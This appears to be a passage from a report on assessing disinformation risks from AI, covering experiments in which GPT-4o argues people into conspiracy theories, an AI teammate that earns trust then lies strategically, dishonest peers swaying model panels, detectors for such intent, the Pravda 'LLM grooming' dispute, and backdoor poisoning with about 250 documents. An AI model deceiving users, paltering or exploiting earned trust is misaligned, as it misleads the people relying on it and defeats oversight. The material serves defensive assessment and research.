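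Action is often the easiest grade to establish in a system that keeps records. In the note scheme, an assessor can remove the ratings cast by fake accounts, recalculate the result and see whether the note would still have appeared. This measures the direct effect of the fake ratings, but it misses their effect on genuine raters who voted differently or stayed away because they thought everyone else had already decided.

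Assessors should state how confident they are in each grade, and should never report "not measured" as "none". OpenAI's category 5 grade for the Russian campaign is based on its reach and one politician's response. Nobody has measured how many Poles or Peruvians think differently about Ukraine because of the campaign.

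## Assessing persuasion by a dishonest model or group member

Records of real campaigns seldom show whether anyone's beliefs changed. Experiments can, because researchers can ask people what they believe before and after exposing them to a dishonest speaker. Researchers have studied conversations between one person and a model, small teams with an AI teammate, and panels of models only. Dishonest models did damage in all three settings, but most experiments measured it within minutes, and none used the strongest models of late 2026.

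### Conversations between one person and a model

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model is better at talking people out of conspiracy theories than into them. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each described a theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 stayed in the study. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory in a typed conversation, where the participant could send up to ten messages. Afterward, the participant rated the theory again.

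| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 |

The version without safeguards had extra training that stopped it refusing requests, and its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. It was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. The standard version had almost the same effects, so OpenAI's safeguards gave participants little protection. Although the average effects were similar in both directions, large changes in belief were more often towards the truth in the first experiment. There, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments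 for it.

No group had a neutral conversation, so the claim that the two effects are equal assumes that ratings would otherwise have stayed the same. If simply discussing a theory makes it seem three points more plausible, the real effects were about 11 points up and 15 down. The gap of about 26 points between the two groups in the first experiment is still solid evidence that their conversations had different effects, because participants were randomly assigned. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India that do include a control group, which reads about the topic on information cards instead of talking to a model.

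Participants liked the misleading model better. They rated its arguments as stronger and less adversarial, said it told them more that they hadn't heard before, and trusted AI more than people who had talked to the debunking model did. A company choosing between the two models by user ratings would have picked the misleading one.

Costello and colleagues then told the misled participants that the AI might have given them false information, and had another copy of the model rebut the first copy's claims. In the first experiment, belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level, and in the second, to 3 points below. The correction had unusual advantages because it came immediately, after an admission of deception, from a system that could read everything the first model had written. A resident who hears from a chatbot that the water is dangerous may never get a correction. The researchers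 didn't question the participants again weeks later, so the experiments don't show how long either the false beliefs or the corrections last.

Telling the model to use only accurate arguments made it less than half as effective at misleading people, but almost as effective at debunking as before. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, sometimes because it started by arguing for the theory and ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, belief still rose, but by about two-thirds less than with the standard version.

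What remained came largely from paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. In the third experiment, an automated fact-checker gave claims supporting conspiracy theories an average accuracy of 90 out of 100, compared with 91 for claims against them. Checking each sentence would therefore miss most of the deception, as it would with "Tests found lead in the city's water". Also, the instruction protects people only when whoever runs the model wants it to be honest.

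These results may not be specific to GPT-4o. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied manipulative conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people, and a smaller run with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people changed beliefs by almost the same amount. This study, too, measured beliefs only right after the conversation.

### What makes a model persuasive, and the cost in accuracy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the subject, tested how persuasive 19 models were on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants in the UK. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and a better prompt up to 27%. These are relative increases, so a 51% gain would turn a 10-point shift in opinion into one of about 15 points. More than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o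 remained a month later.

Model size and tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), developers can train very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. An attacker therefore doesn't need a leading company's model and can avoid that company's safeguards by training a small one.

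The most persuasive models packed their messages with factual claims. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the preprint of the same study, the researchers assigned prompts to conversations at random, counted how many checkable claims each prompt produced on average, and compared that number with how far people's attitudes moved. Prompts that produced more claims moved attitudes further. A prompt can also change the tone or structure of a model's messages, so the comparison doesn't prove that the number of claims caused the persuasion.

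Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where requiring the model to be accurate did not weaken the debunking. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that a model arguing against a well-studied conspiracy theory has plenty of true facts to use, while a model pushed to make as many claims as possible on any political issue runs out of them and adds doubtful ones.

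Participants in such experiments have agreed to a conversation, whereas people outside them can close the chat window. According to *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, persuasiveness depends on how the models are used and can't be taken for granted, and conversations may work better than single messages. An estimate from a ten-message conversation is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a single AI-written post would be.

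Testing persuasion on models instead of people would be cheaper but unreliable. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of which arguments would change people's minds with what actually had, and found only slight agreement. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to novelty and emotion. Underestimating novelty is a serious weakness here, because people in the conspiracy experiments said the misleading model gave them more new information.

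### An AI teammate that becomes dishonest

An AI team member can earn trust and then exploit it. In *Learning to Lie* (2025, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026), Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues had 25 teams of three university students play 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered a question alone, saw the AI's answer, discussed it, and divided influence points among themselves and the AI. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, then learned the correct answer. If all three students gave the AI 40% of their points and it was wrong, the team could earn at most 60% of the points available.

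For the first ten rounds, the AI was honest and right 75% of the time. It then attacked for 15 rounds. Before each answer, a planning program predicted how the students' trust would change and chose whether to tell the truth or lie. When it lied, the AI sided with the most accurate student so far if that student was wrong in that round. The lie then looked like a reasonable mistake that a trusted person had also made. The planner also assumed that the AI would answer correctly whenever all three students did.

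The same method would suit an attack on the note scheme. An AI reviewer could rate notes accurately for months, then support a false one after a respected volunteer misreads a certificate.

Musaffar and colleagues tried two ways of predicting trust. With a small neural network trained on data about how players allocate points, the scores of 13 teams fell significantly (p < 0.01). With a simpler psychological model, the scores of 12 teams also seemed to fall, but that drop could have been chance (p = 0.12). PaperNotes' *Learning to Lie*, an automated summary of the conference version, gives the drops as 24% and 15%.

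Those drops compare each team with its own first ten rounds. No team played all 25 rounds with an honest AI, so tiredness could account for some of the drop. The study also had no AI that made the same number of mistakes at random, a comparison that would show how much harm came from clever timing and how much from bad answers. The neural network did significantly more damage than the psychological model, which at least suggests that planning mattered.

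The students gave the neural network's answers fewer and fewer points as its mistakes accumulated, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the students reacted only after significant harm. They also failed to shift their trust to their best human player. The game revealed the right answer after every round, whereas members of the note scheme may not learn for months that a note was wrong, if they learn at all.

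Models were not reliably better than the students at deciding whom to trust. Musaffar and colleagues gave four models each player's record, the answers and the team's chat, but not the questions, and asked them to divide the points. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the students over the whole game, while GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse. All four did worse under the attack. Performance fell most for the two models that reason step by step, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, partly because they had done better before the attack began. The models couldn't check any facts, so a model that can look things up might resist better.

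Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, tested whether an outside model could spot the attack from records of the same games. Given ten rounds at a time, o3 and GPT-4.1 correctly labelled the AI as helpful or hostile just over 80% of the time, but GPT-4o did no better than guessing. Given a single round, every model without special training called the AI helpful every time. After training on 50 examples, GPT-4.1 mini caught all the hostile rounds but also flagged about 18% of the helpful ones.

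A rule that accuses an AI after three flagged rounds was right about 78% of the time, the best of the thresholds tested. But if false alarms occurred independently in 18% of rounds, about a quarter of honest AI teammates would be wrongly accused within ten rounds. The model may also have partly learned to tell early rounds from late ones, because every helpful round came before every hostile one.

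### Panels in which one model decides

In many AI systems, one model gathers opinions from others and gives the final answer. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how such a model's answers change when some of its five peers lie. The dishonest peers all argued for the same wrong option, while the honest peers tried to answer correctly. By default, every peer gave one sentence of reasoning. The deciding model read all five opinions in random order and chose an answer.

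The table gives the percentage of correct answers to one set of questions about short passages that mention people's race or ethnicity. Each passage states the answer, so the deciding model could find it without help.

| Deciding model | Alone | Five honest peers | 1 dishonest | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91 | 91 | 86 | 83 | 76 | 68 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94 | 94 | 91 | 73 | 48 | 33 | 24 |
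| Gemma 3 12B | 99 | 99 | 98 | 96 | 77 | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 91 | 75 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 79 | 60 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 91 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 78 | 65 | 52 |

Most of the models stayed accurate with one or two liars but became much less accurate once three liars formed a majority. Qwen2.5 14B was an exception and lost 21 points with only two. On some other questions, the largest drop came with more liars. On passages about gender where the answer was left open and the correct response was "unknown", GPT-4o scored 96% with two liars, 83% with three and 38% with four. A single honest peer could make a large difference, as in Asch's experiments with people. Gemma's score in the table fell from 46% to 8% when no honest peer remained.

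Reasoning before answering helped only somewhat. Ko and colleagues also tested o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with GPT-4o as the dishonest peers. On the questions in the table, it scored 99% with two dishonest peers, 88% with three and 72% with five. When the passages about race left the answer open, three dishonest peers cut its score from 99% to 67%.

The deciding model's instructions probably made it more compliant. They told it to combine the views of all the agents and to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents". A model that follows them will give weight to a majority even when it can see that the majority is wrong. An assessor should test both the real panel's instructions and a version that tells the model to work out its own answer first.

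Three other things affected how much damage the liars did.

- Length: One dishonest peer became more persuasive when it wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence. Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on passages that stated the answer, but almost nothing on passages that left it open.
- Capability: With three dishonest peers, Qwen2.5 7B scored 30% on a set of difficult exam questions when the peers were copies of itself and 23% when they were the larger Qwen2.5 14B. GPT-4o peers left it at 25%. Ko and colleagues suggest that models are more easily swayed by their own family, but peers built on Gemma 3 12B, from a different family, brought it down to 22%.
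- Style: Claims of expertise and formal-sounding logic made the liars more effective against Qwen2.5 14B on exam questions. Emotional language also worked when a passage left the answer open. None of the styles made the liars more effective against the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, and some made them less so.

A length limit is therefore an easy protection to try. It would also stop an honest peer from explaining a complicated point, so an assessor needs to check how much harm it does when everyone is honest.

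### Why discussion helps honest groups and harms infiltrated ones

Honest peers help because they sometimes notice a mistake. GPT-4o answered 47% of the exam's science and mathematics questions correctly alone and 54% after reading five honest opinions. With one dishonest peer it scored 51%, with two 48%, with three 41%, and with five 20%. Consulting the panel therefore improved its score only when no more than two members lied.

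These figures also imply a limit on how often attackers can infiltrate the panel before GPT-4o would do better alone. If the panel is otherwise honest, the limit is about 21% of cases when attackers control all five peers and about 56% when they control three. Some of the other models gained almost nothing from honest peers on these questions, so even rare infiltration would make them do worse with the panel than alone.

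A debate gives members several chances to respond to each other. Its supporters assume that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, an assumption that *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* states explicitly. When everyone is honest, the best-supported answer should gradually win people over, but a liar can exploit the same willingness to change one's mind.

Making a member less willing to change its mind limits the damage a liar can do, but it also reduces the benefit of honest objections. In a made-up example, a member starts out right 70% of the time and corrects a wrong answer in 60% of cases when an honest peer objects. If honest peers object to all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, its accuracy rises to 88%. If a liar instead supports every wrong answer and objects to every right one, and persuades the member to abandon 30% of the right ones, accuracy falls to 49%.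 If the member were half as willing to change its mind, its accuracy would be about 60% with the liar and 79% with the honest peers.

*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) found that one persuasive dishonest agent could lower a debating group's accuracy by 10–40% and raise agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents, debate rounds or simple warnings in the prompt did not reliably help. Choosing the best of several drafts and looking up documents to support an argument are common ways to improve a model's answers, but they could strengthen the attack by making a false argument look more credible.

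This result looks worse than Ko and colleagues' finding that most models withstood a single liar. The difference may lie in how often members speak, since Ko and colleagues' peers each gave one opinion and never heard the others. In a debate, a liar who convinces two honest members produces three wrong opinions, and a deciding model would see a majority for the wrong answer. The two studies differ in other ways too, so a defender should test the panel with and without debate before allowing it.

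An inaccurate member can influence a group even without an attacker. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had GPT-4.1, Qwen-VL and Grok-4.20 debate what was wrong with plants in photographs. In 324 cases, Qwen-VL changed its diagnosis and credited Grok's reasoning. Grok changed its diagnosis in only 1.3% of cases, although it was among the least accurate of the three. It had the same advantage as the account in DeGroot's model that never changes its opinion.

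### Benchmarks of resistance to pressure

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests how models respond to both misleading arguments and valid corrections over several turns, checking their positions after each one. Testing both matters because a benchmark that rewarded a model only for keeping its answer would give a perfect score to one that never corrected its mistakes. Under sustained misleading pressure, GPT-4o's accuracy on difficult exam questions was only 27%.

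Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, tested a less familiar kind of pressure than disputing a model's answer. Their 90 questions use philosophical arguments to challenge whether the model can know anything, hold values or have a lasting identity, then ask whether it has changed its position. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super gave way at least partly in 23% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 46% and the small Ministral 8B in 87%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B gave way in 29% of cases at its low reasoning setting and 37% at its medium one, so more time to reason did not make it more resistant.

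Most of these were partial concessions, and a model that admits some uncertainty after a philosophical argument may be behaving sensibly. Only 1–12% of responses gave way completely. Nemotron had the lowest total, but it gave way completely in 10% of responses, the second-highest rate. When the pressure continued over several turns, Nemotron became worse in 32% of cases, compared with 5% for Mistral Small 3.1, which had looked much weaker after a single turn. A single-turn benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave as a member of a long discussion. Another model scored the answers, and it agreed with a human 78% of the time on whether a model had given way.

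### What an assessor should measure

For a panel, the assessor can reuse the set of claims, already known to be true or false, that was used to measure correlated error, and should use the same claims in every condition.

1. Each member answers alone, as does the model or person who makes the final decision.
2. The group decides with honest members only.
3. The group decides with one dishonest member, then two, and so on, until it does worse than its decision-maker would alone.

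Comparing the first two results shows whether the group is worth using. The third shows how many dishonest members it takes to cancel that benefit. The dishonest members should agree on one wrong answer, write at different lengths and include the most capable model an attacker could easily get. If members normally debate, they should also debate in the test.

Overall accuracy can hide changes on individual claims. A panel that gets 75 of 100 claims right both alone and after discussion may have corrected ten mistakes and introduced ten new ones. An attacker who chooses the claim will choose one that the group can be talked out of, so the assessor should record how many right answers became wrong and how many wrong ones became right. The set of claims also has to be large, because with 200 claims and accuracy near 75%, each score has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which could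 easily hide the effect of one dishonest peer. Comparing results claim by claim reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

When people take part, the assessor should survey them before and after the discussion and again some weeks later. The comparison group should read the same information without a persuader. Another group should receive a correction after a realistic delay, from someone who hasn't seen the whole conversation. When the AI is a member of a team, it also helps to include teams whose AI is wrong equally often but at random, to separate the effect of planned deception from that of ordinary unreliability.

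A member's good record is weak evidence of how it will behave when it could gain by lying. Someone who tested the AI during the first ten rounds of the trivia game would have found a helpful teammate that was right 75% of the time. Tests therefore need to continue after a member has gained influence.

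## Assessing corrupted sources

An honest member of a group can still pass on a falsehood if an adversary has corrupted their sources. Suppose the AI writer in the note scheme has a perfect record, and someone publishes a web page with invented lead readings for the town's water. The AI writer may find the page and draft a note that links to it as evidence, and the raters could not have foreseen the error from its earlier notes.

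Planted material can reach a model's answers by three routes. The model may have learned it from its training data. A chatbot connected to a search engine may retrieve it, as many chatbots do for recent news. Or it may be an earlier model's answer that someone published and that people and models now cite as if it were independent evidence.

| Route | How soon planted material can affect answers | How long the effect can last |
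|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Within hours | Until the page disappears, better pages outrank it or the chatbot's developer blocks the site |
| Training data | When a developer next trains a model, often months later | As long as people use that model, though further training may weaken it |
| Recycled model output | As soon as someone publishes an answer | Possibly longer than the original page, because each copy needs its own correction |

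One page can take all three routes. A chatbot may retrieve it today, a volunteer may paste the chatbot's answer into an encyclopedia, and a developer may train next year's model on both the page and the article.

### The Talarico video

In a video posted on X on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a speaker falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of assaulting him in 2012. The speaker said Talarico had been his teacher. Shalev (2026) reports in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* that someone had opened the account in September under a real man's name and photograph, then waited a month before posting. Fifteen bots shared the video at once, and an account with 185,000 followers also shared it. In *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) puts the audience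 at more than 850,000 on the first day, before X suspended the account.

The man whose identity the account had stolen said he was not the person in the video, and San Antonio police had no report of an assault. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, attributed the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had made a similar false accusation against Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota in 2024. A week later, MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) described other videos that misused real people's names and photographs against two Democratic Senate candidates.

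The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary that Google shows with its search results, but the pages it cited didn't mention the accusation. A reader who saw those links but didn't open them would have assumed that news outlets had reported it. Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterm elections a month earlier.

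### Data voids

The chatbots failed in a data void, a topic on which so little reliable information exists yet that whatever is published first dominates. Before 20 October, nobody had denied that Talarico assaulted this man, because nobody had claimed it. A search the next morning could easily find posts about the video, but rebuttals were only starting to appear. Graphika published its attribution that same Wednesday.

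Voids around breaking news usually close within days, once journalists and fact-checkers cover the story. Others can stay open for years because nobody has a reason to write about the subject. Plenty of pages discuss lead in drinking water, but perhaps none discusses lead at one particular pumping station. An attacker who invents a scandal there faces almost no competing pages. An assessor can look for such gaps by searching for the questions residents are likely to ask and checking whether any reliable page answers them.

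A chatbot's wording matters too. "A former pupil has accused Talarico" would be close to true, since a video did contain the accusation, but it would also spread the smear. It would be better to say that the accusation came from a new account and that no reliable outlet had confirmed it. CFR wants chatbots to tell users when information is limited or thinly sourced, as many search engines already do.

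CFR also cautions that Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them. The evidence shows that the chatbots repeated a planted claim within a day, but not how many voters asked them about it. The video's 850,000 views can't be used to estimate that number.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers have argued since early 2025 about whether Russia is deliberately planting material for chatbots to find. The argument centres on Pravda, a network of well over a hundred pro-Kremlin websites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and influencers, and look independent of each other.

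In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) presented NewsGuard's case that the Pravda network was deliberately targeting chatbots rather than human readers. They counted 3.6 million Pravda articles in 2024 and quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that pushing their narratives could "change worldwide AI". The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier, called the practice "LLM grooming". Schroeder and colleagues find deliberate targeting plausible because the sites are hard to use, attract few visitors and duplicate articles across hundreds of web addresses. This design makes little sense for human readers but could suit the programs that collect text for AI developers.

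NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread. According to United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, testers asked each chatbot about each claim in an innocent, a leading and a "malign" way, which produced 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of the answers, and seven of the ten cited Pravda articles.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test in April 2025 and reached a different conclusion. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate copies of each chatbot in each city. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit, three covered widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers referred to a Pravda site, almost all of them in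 reply to the questions about obscure Pravda stories, and only four of the 34 used the link to support the falsehood.

Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids. They argue that a chatbot cites Pravda when someone asks about a detail that no reputable outlet has covered, and that it usually warns the user even then. They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation as if the chatbots had endorsed them.

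Pravda looks less important in later audits, though they measured different things. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) repeated the company's test in May. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, in five languages, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation.

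| Audit | Date | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | March 2025 | 450 | 34% repeated a false claim, 18% gave no answer and 48% debunked it |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 416 | 5% supported a false claim, and 8% referred to a Pravda site |
| NewsGuard | May 2025 | Not stated | 24% repeated a false claim or gave no answer |
| Maristany de las Casas | October 2025 | 300 | 18% cited a source tied to the Russian state, with only two links to Pravda |

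NewsGuard's figure for May compares with 52% in March if non-answers count as failures in both months. The improvement is large, but some of it may come from easier questions, because NewsGuard tests claims that are in the news at the time. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney informally retried some of NewsGuard's questions, and the chatbots rejected the false claims and cited no Pravda sites (UTS, 2025).

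The audits disagree partly because their questions were worded differently. In Maristany de las Casas's audit, chatbots cited Russian state sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded material to support a fixed opinion. Citing state media is also different from endorsing it, so these rates can't be compared directly with the rates of repetition in the other audits.

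The samples are also smaller than they look. Alyukov and colleagues asked each of their 13 questions 32 times, and NewsGuard tested each of its 15 claims 30 times. Repeating a question shows how consistently chatbots answer it, but not much about how they would answer a different one. A few unusually easy or difficult claims could change either result a lot.

NewsGuard's 34% also does not show that the Pravda network succeeded. The German broadcaster DW describes an earlier NewsGuard test, not restricted to Russian propaganda, in which chatbots confirmed slightly more than a quarter of false claims. If chatbots repeat false claims of many kinds nearly as often as they repeat Pravda's, the network's many articles may have had little effect.

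The argument for data voids also has a weakness. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would make Pravda appear in answers to all kinds of questions, not just obscure ones. But planted articles would have the most effect where they had the least competition, so a deliberate campaign could also make Pravda appear mainly in answers to obscure questions. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whereas a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche subjects. That is reasonable evidence against careful targeting, but an operator who didn't choose subjects carefully could still hope to influence chatbots by publishing in large volumes.

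The two sides are partly answering different questions. NewsGuard focuses more on what the network is trying to do, and Alyukov and colleagues on how often it succeeds. Ridl, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, also considers their findings compatible. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) even uses data voids to explain how propaganda reaches chatbots. The audits suggest that someone asking an ordinary question in late 2025 was unlikely to get an answer based on Pravda. They are much less reassuring about questions on obscure claims or claims only a few hours old.

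### Planted material in training data

The audits mostly tested chatbots that could search the web, so they can't show whether Pravda had changed what the models had learned in training. An assessor can often tell whether a false claim came from search or training by asking the same question with web search turned off. If the claim disappears, the chatbot probably got it from search. If it remains, and it predates the model's training cutoff, training is the more likely source. A developer can't simply delete a page from a model that has already learned from it, but can immediately stop retrieving from a site. However, the network keeps adding new addresses, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*.

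*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. It found 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even the later figure is a tiny share of the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release. Developers also filter the archive before training, so a page in Common Crawl may never reach a model.

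To see what does get through, DFRLab gave a large Llama model the opening sentence of known articles and checked whether it could continue them. The model reproduced almost word for word a false story by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that story at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. Nor could it reproduce pages from a Chinese network, because their text loaded only in a browser that ran the page's code and the archive had saved the pages without it.

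The Llama model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test provides no evidence about Pravda itself. A model that can recite an article also won't necessarily repeat its claims when someone asks about the subject.

An attacker can get material into such an archive without owning a website. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it can be planted in public discussion areas on other people's sites. They also developed a method for estimating how much planted text survives both the collection of web pages and the developer's filtering. It is hard to judge the risk from the number of planted pages without such an estimate.

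Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many harmful documents an attacker would need to get into a model's training text. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and included documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. One hundred documents did not work, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 or so documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

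For this kind of attack, the result is strong evidence against the common assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. DFRLab overstates the result by citing it as showing that 250 documents can compromise a model's answers. The models behaved normally unless the phrase appeared, and Souly and colleagues did not try to train false claims into them.

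Changing a factual belief is probably harder than planting a response to an unusual phrase. No other document in the training data shows what should follow the phrase, so the planted examples have no competition, whereas a false claim about the legal limit for lead would compete with every accurate page on the subject. Souly and colleagues also don't establish whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents, or whether the effect survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In one of their experiments, additional training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

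### False facts and the decisions built on them

Some experiments have tried to change models' factual beliefs directly. *Layer of Truth* (2025) examines whether repeated misinformation can overwrite facts that a model already holds, and compares this with people's tendency to find familiar claims more believable. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found that repeated misinformation can overwrite such facts, but that a model's answer to a direct question poorly predicts how the model uses the fact.

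Tian and Rizoiu further trained eight models on text that gave some countries the wrong capital, with 1,000 false statements for each. They trained other copies on the same text with the correct capitals. When asked directly, the models trained on false capitals preferred the false capital 96–100% of the time. Tian and Rizoiu then had each model answer seven yes-or-no questions about which of eight cities was the capital, and used a fixed rule to turn the answers into a choice. With this method, the models trained on false capitals chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the copies trained on correct ones.

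That figure understates the damage. Overall accuracy in the game fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, partly because a mixture of true and false answers could point to a third city. Even when the model stated a fact correctly in the direct test, its use of that fact in the game sometimes still favoured the false capital. Training on the true facts afterwards corrected the direct answers but not the decisions based on them. An AI writer might therefore state the legal limit for lead correctly and still misjudge whether a reading exceeds it.

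Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. After training on the posts, models claimed in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Most of the questions had not mentioned arson. Models often repeated the misleading story even when they left out the inflated number, so checking only the number would have missed it.

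The false posts made up 1.76% of the text in the bushfire training, about 11,000 times the poisoned share of the training text for the largest models that Souly and colleagues poisoned. These results show what can happen once a model has learned a false story, but not that a few hundred planted web pages would be enough to teach it one.

### Fake think tanks

People and models both use signs of authority, such as footnotes and an institution's name, to decide which pages to trust, and an attacker can manufacture those signs. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing reports about Israel and the Palestinians on 6 August 2026 and put out at least 100 in just over a week. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* found that none had a named author. A small disclaimer on the site disclosed that an American firm, Piro, had created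 the institute for the Israeli government's advertising agency.

Several details suggest that the reports were meant for chatbots. Many of their titles resemble questions someone might type into a chatbot, and the reports answer in a neutral tone with many statistics. Invoices show payments of $900,000 and $100,000 to Piro, which advertises a service for influencing how models describe its clients. According to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, the site also has a special file that helps language models read it. The two outlets tested articles with detection programs, which classified all of them as AI-written, though such programs can be wrong.

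Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg said the firm's work for Israel puts accurate, sourced facts on the public record and counters misinformation. Some of the reports do contradict Israeli government positions, and Piro files each one with the US Department of Justice, as the law on foreign agents requires. But the site gives a false impression of independence. It describes the research it cites as peer-reviewed and academic, but its sources often include the Israeli army and foreign ministry. A careful reader can find the disclaimer, but a chatbot that takes one paragraph from a report may leave it out. Neither outlet showed that chatbots had used the institute's reports, so the case is better evidence that there was an attempt to influence them than that it succeeded.

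The International Burke Institute, the Russian operation that promoted a "sovereignty index", used real scholars' work and names to appear credible. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited an article on migration to a professor of food science. It also claimed famous experts as members. The Council on Foreign Relations found at least three of its current or former experts on the list, and none of them had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. The operators also tried to place fake papers under invented names on genuine academic sites, where people and models might have taken them for research.

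An assessor can check such an institution most quickly by contacting the people and organisations it names. Counting its footnotes is much less useful, because they may be accurate but cite only one side, or support a claim other than the one in the text.

### Four sources with one origin

Copies of a planted claim can also make it look well supported. Suppose the note scheme's AI writer finds four sources reporting that the town's water has twice the legal limit of lead. It drafts a note saying four sources confirm the problem. A volunteer then asks where each source got the figure.

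| Source | Where it got the figure | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| An anonymous blog | An unnamed "leaked test" | The original claim |
| A local news site | The blog | Nothing |
| A chatbot's answer, posted on a forum | The news site | Nothing |
| A report from a policy institute | The forum post | Nothing |

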